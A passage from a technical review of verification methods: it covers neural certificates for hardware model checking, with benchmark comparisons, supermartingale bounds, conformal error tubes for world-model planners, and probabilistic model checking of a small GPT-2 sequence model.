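In q₁, a suitable V is the number of steps until the buffer is next full, plus one. V is 14 just after the buffer starts to empty, 8 when the buffer is empty, and 2 when it needs one more packet. In q₀, V is always 14. The formula for q₁ would jump from 1 to 14 when the full buffer starts to empty again, but the automaton cannot continue from q₁ when the buffer is full, so this jump never occurs.

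The training data are single steps from random runs, which start in random states. For each step the training penalty is

max(0, V(next) − V(now) + m),

where the margin m is positive if the step starts in q₁ and 0 otherwise. When the penalty is zero on all the data, the program rounds the weights to fixed-point numbers and asks an SMT solver for any possible step that breaks a condition. If the solver finds one, it joins the training data. If none exists, the proof is complete. The query contains one copy of the transition relation, however long the runs are.

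### Comparison with hardware model checkers

Giacobbe and colleagues tested the method on 194 tasks, created by varying the sizes of ten hardware designs. The networks had hidden layers of eight and five units. Each tool had five hours per task. The table gives the totals and the results for five of the designs.

| Design | Tasks | Neural certificates | ABC | nuXmv | Commercial tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
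| All ten designs | 194 | 180 | 57 | 117 | 156 |
| Seven-segment display | 30 | 30 | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Delay | 32 | 32 | 6 | 24 | 19 |
| Gray code | 33 | 33 | 13 | 24 | 22 |
| UART transmitter | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| VGA | 10 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 10 |

The neural method was faster than both academic tools on 67% of the tasks and faster than the commercial one on 75%. On the UART transmitter, which sends data one bit at a time, the other tools took less than a second, while the neural method took a few minutes. The transmitter does no arithmetic on its data, so widening the data register hardly affects a symbolic checker. On the VGA design, training never reached zero penalty, so there was no certificate to check.

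These designs suited the method. Counters and word-level arithmetic are common in hardware, and a counter often gives a natural measure of the steps remaining. Giacobbe and colleagues caution that the results may not carry over to other designs. The comparison also left out rIC3.

### Whether certificates only move the difficulty

The conditions must hold for every possible step, so the difficulty may move from searching the state space to checking the certificate. The measurements partly support this, since checking took longer than training on 97% of the tasks and at least ten times as long on 46%. The conditions also cover steps from unreachable states, and such a step can make a certificate fail, as state 5 did for the claim that the counter is not at 7.

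Abate (2025) argues in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* that certificates can potentially reduce the state explosion caused by finite abstractions, because they don't require building one. Abate acknowledges that the work then shifts to finding the certificate.

Complexity theory partly supports the reply. The full model-checking problem for these designs is PSPACE-complete, which is probably much harder than SAT. Checking a given certificate is easier, because a single step is always enough to refute a wrong one. This helps only if the certificate is small. Giacobbe and colleagues note that a large enough network could in theory store a value for every state, which would bring back the explosion. Certificates are therefore promising for systems where a simple function is enough to show that the property holds, just as IC3 is efficient when a few short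 clauses are enough.

For a neural dynamics model f, the query would contain one copy of f and two small copies of V, one for the state before the step and one for the state after, so checking it should be about as hard as checking other queries about a single pass through f. It is less clear whether a small certificate would exist. The buffer has one because its designer used a counter, and a learned model might have one if it reproduces a physical quantity that steadily decreases, such as energy. However, even a small prediction error could make that quantity rise in some state and invalidate the proof.

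Certificates can also handle transitions with random outcomes, such as those of the Dreamer models. Some of the rules that Abate surveys use supermartingales, functions whose expected value never increases from one step to the next. If a supermartingale V is never negative and is at least 1 in every bad state, the probability of ever reaching a bad state when starting from s₀ is at most V(s₀).

For example, let a counter start at 2 and go up or down by 1 with equal probability until it reaches 0 or 100. If 100 is the bad state, V can be the counter's value divided by 100. The expected change in V is zero, so the probability of ever reaching 100 is at most 2%.

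### Error bounds from held-out data

A supermartingale proves a probability that holds for the model. In *Pixels to Proofs*, Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) used probabilities to account for the difference between a model and the real system. Their robots plan with a latent world model that receives only camera images, so the researchers had no equations from which to prove an error bound and estimated one with conformal prediction instead.

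They set aside some recorded transitions and scored each by how far the model's prediction was from the encoded next image. To keep the total failure probability over T steps to at most δ, they chose a limit that a new score should exceed with probability at most δ/T. For δ = 5% and T = 20, that is 0.25% per step, which requires at least 399 held-out transitions.

The planner then computes a tube around its plan. For each future step, the tube contains every latent state that is possible if errors stay within the limit. The planner accepts only plans whose tubes stay close to the training data and away from states that a classifier labels unsafe. The classifier's threshold also comes from held-out data.

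Nath and colleagues proved that the latent state stays inside the tube for all T steps with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof assumes that errors during operation are exchangeable with those on the held-out data, which roughly means both come from the same distribution. A planner can break this assumption by steering the robot into unfamiliar situations. Nath and colleagues tried to prevent this by varying the starts and goals in the held-out data and keeping the tubes near familiar states.

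In tests with random starts and goals, the planner kept a simulated robot arm within its joint limits in every run. It kept a rope away from an obstacle in every run, compared with 78% for the best alternative, and kept a gripper below a height limit in 94% of runs, compared with 31%. Planning took 0.36 to 0.65 seconds per step.

The method avoids state explosion by examining only the surroundings of one plan, so its guarantee covers only that plan, from one starting point and for a fixed number of steps.

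### Pruning unlikely sequences

Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, left the model unchanged and ignored its least likely behaviour. Their main example is a small GPT-2 network that takes a description of a machine part and writes a list of manufacturing operations, one token at a time. Its vocabulary has 53 tokens, so there are about 3 × 10^34 possible sequences of 20 tokens.

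Their program builds a tree of sequences for each part. It follows a token only if the network gives it a probability of at least 0.5%, and abandons a sequence whose total probability falls below 0.01%. It sends all the discarded probability to a special end state. This produces a Markov chain, a transition system with a probability for each transition, and the model checker PRISM calculates how likely each outcome is. The chains had an average of 16 states for a version of the network trained on 10% of the data, and 934 for one trained on 1%.

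The discarded probability determines how precise the answer is. Suppose 90% of the probability leads to correct lists, 3% leads to lists in the wrong order, and the program discards the remaining 7%. The true probability of a correct list is then between 90% and 97%, and the probability of a wrong order is between 3% and 10%. If these intervals are too wide, the program expands the most likely discarded branches.

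This analysis revealed risks that a test score had not shown. One version of the network gave the correct list for every part in the test set when it always chose the most likely token, but more than 9% of its probability lay on other lists, which it could produce if it sampled tokens instead. Any violation in the tree is one the network can produce, but finding none does not rule violations out, because one may lie in a discarded branch.

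The same approach could in principle work for a Dreamer model. Each state in the tree is a complete history, which determines the real-valued recurrent state, so that state would cause no difficulty. But if each of Dreamer's 32 discrete variables had just two likely values, a single step would have more than four billion likely successors. The discarded probability also accumulates. If the program discarded 1% at each step, about 39% would be lost after 50 steps, and the interval for the probability of reaching a bad state would be at least that wide.
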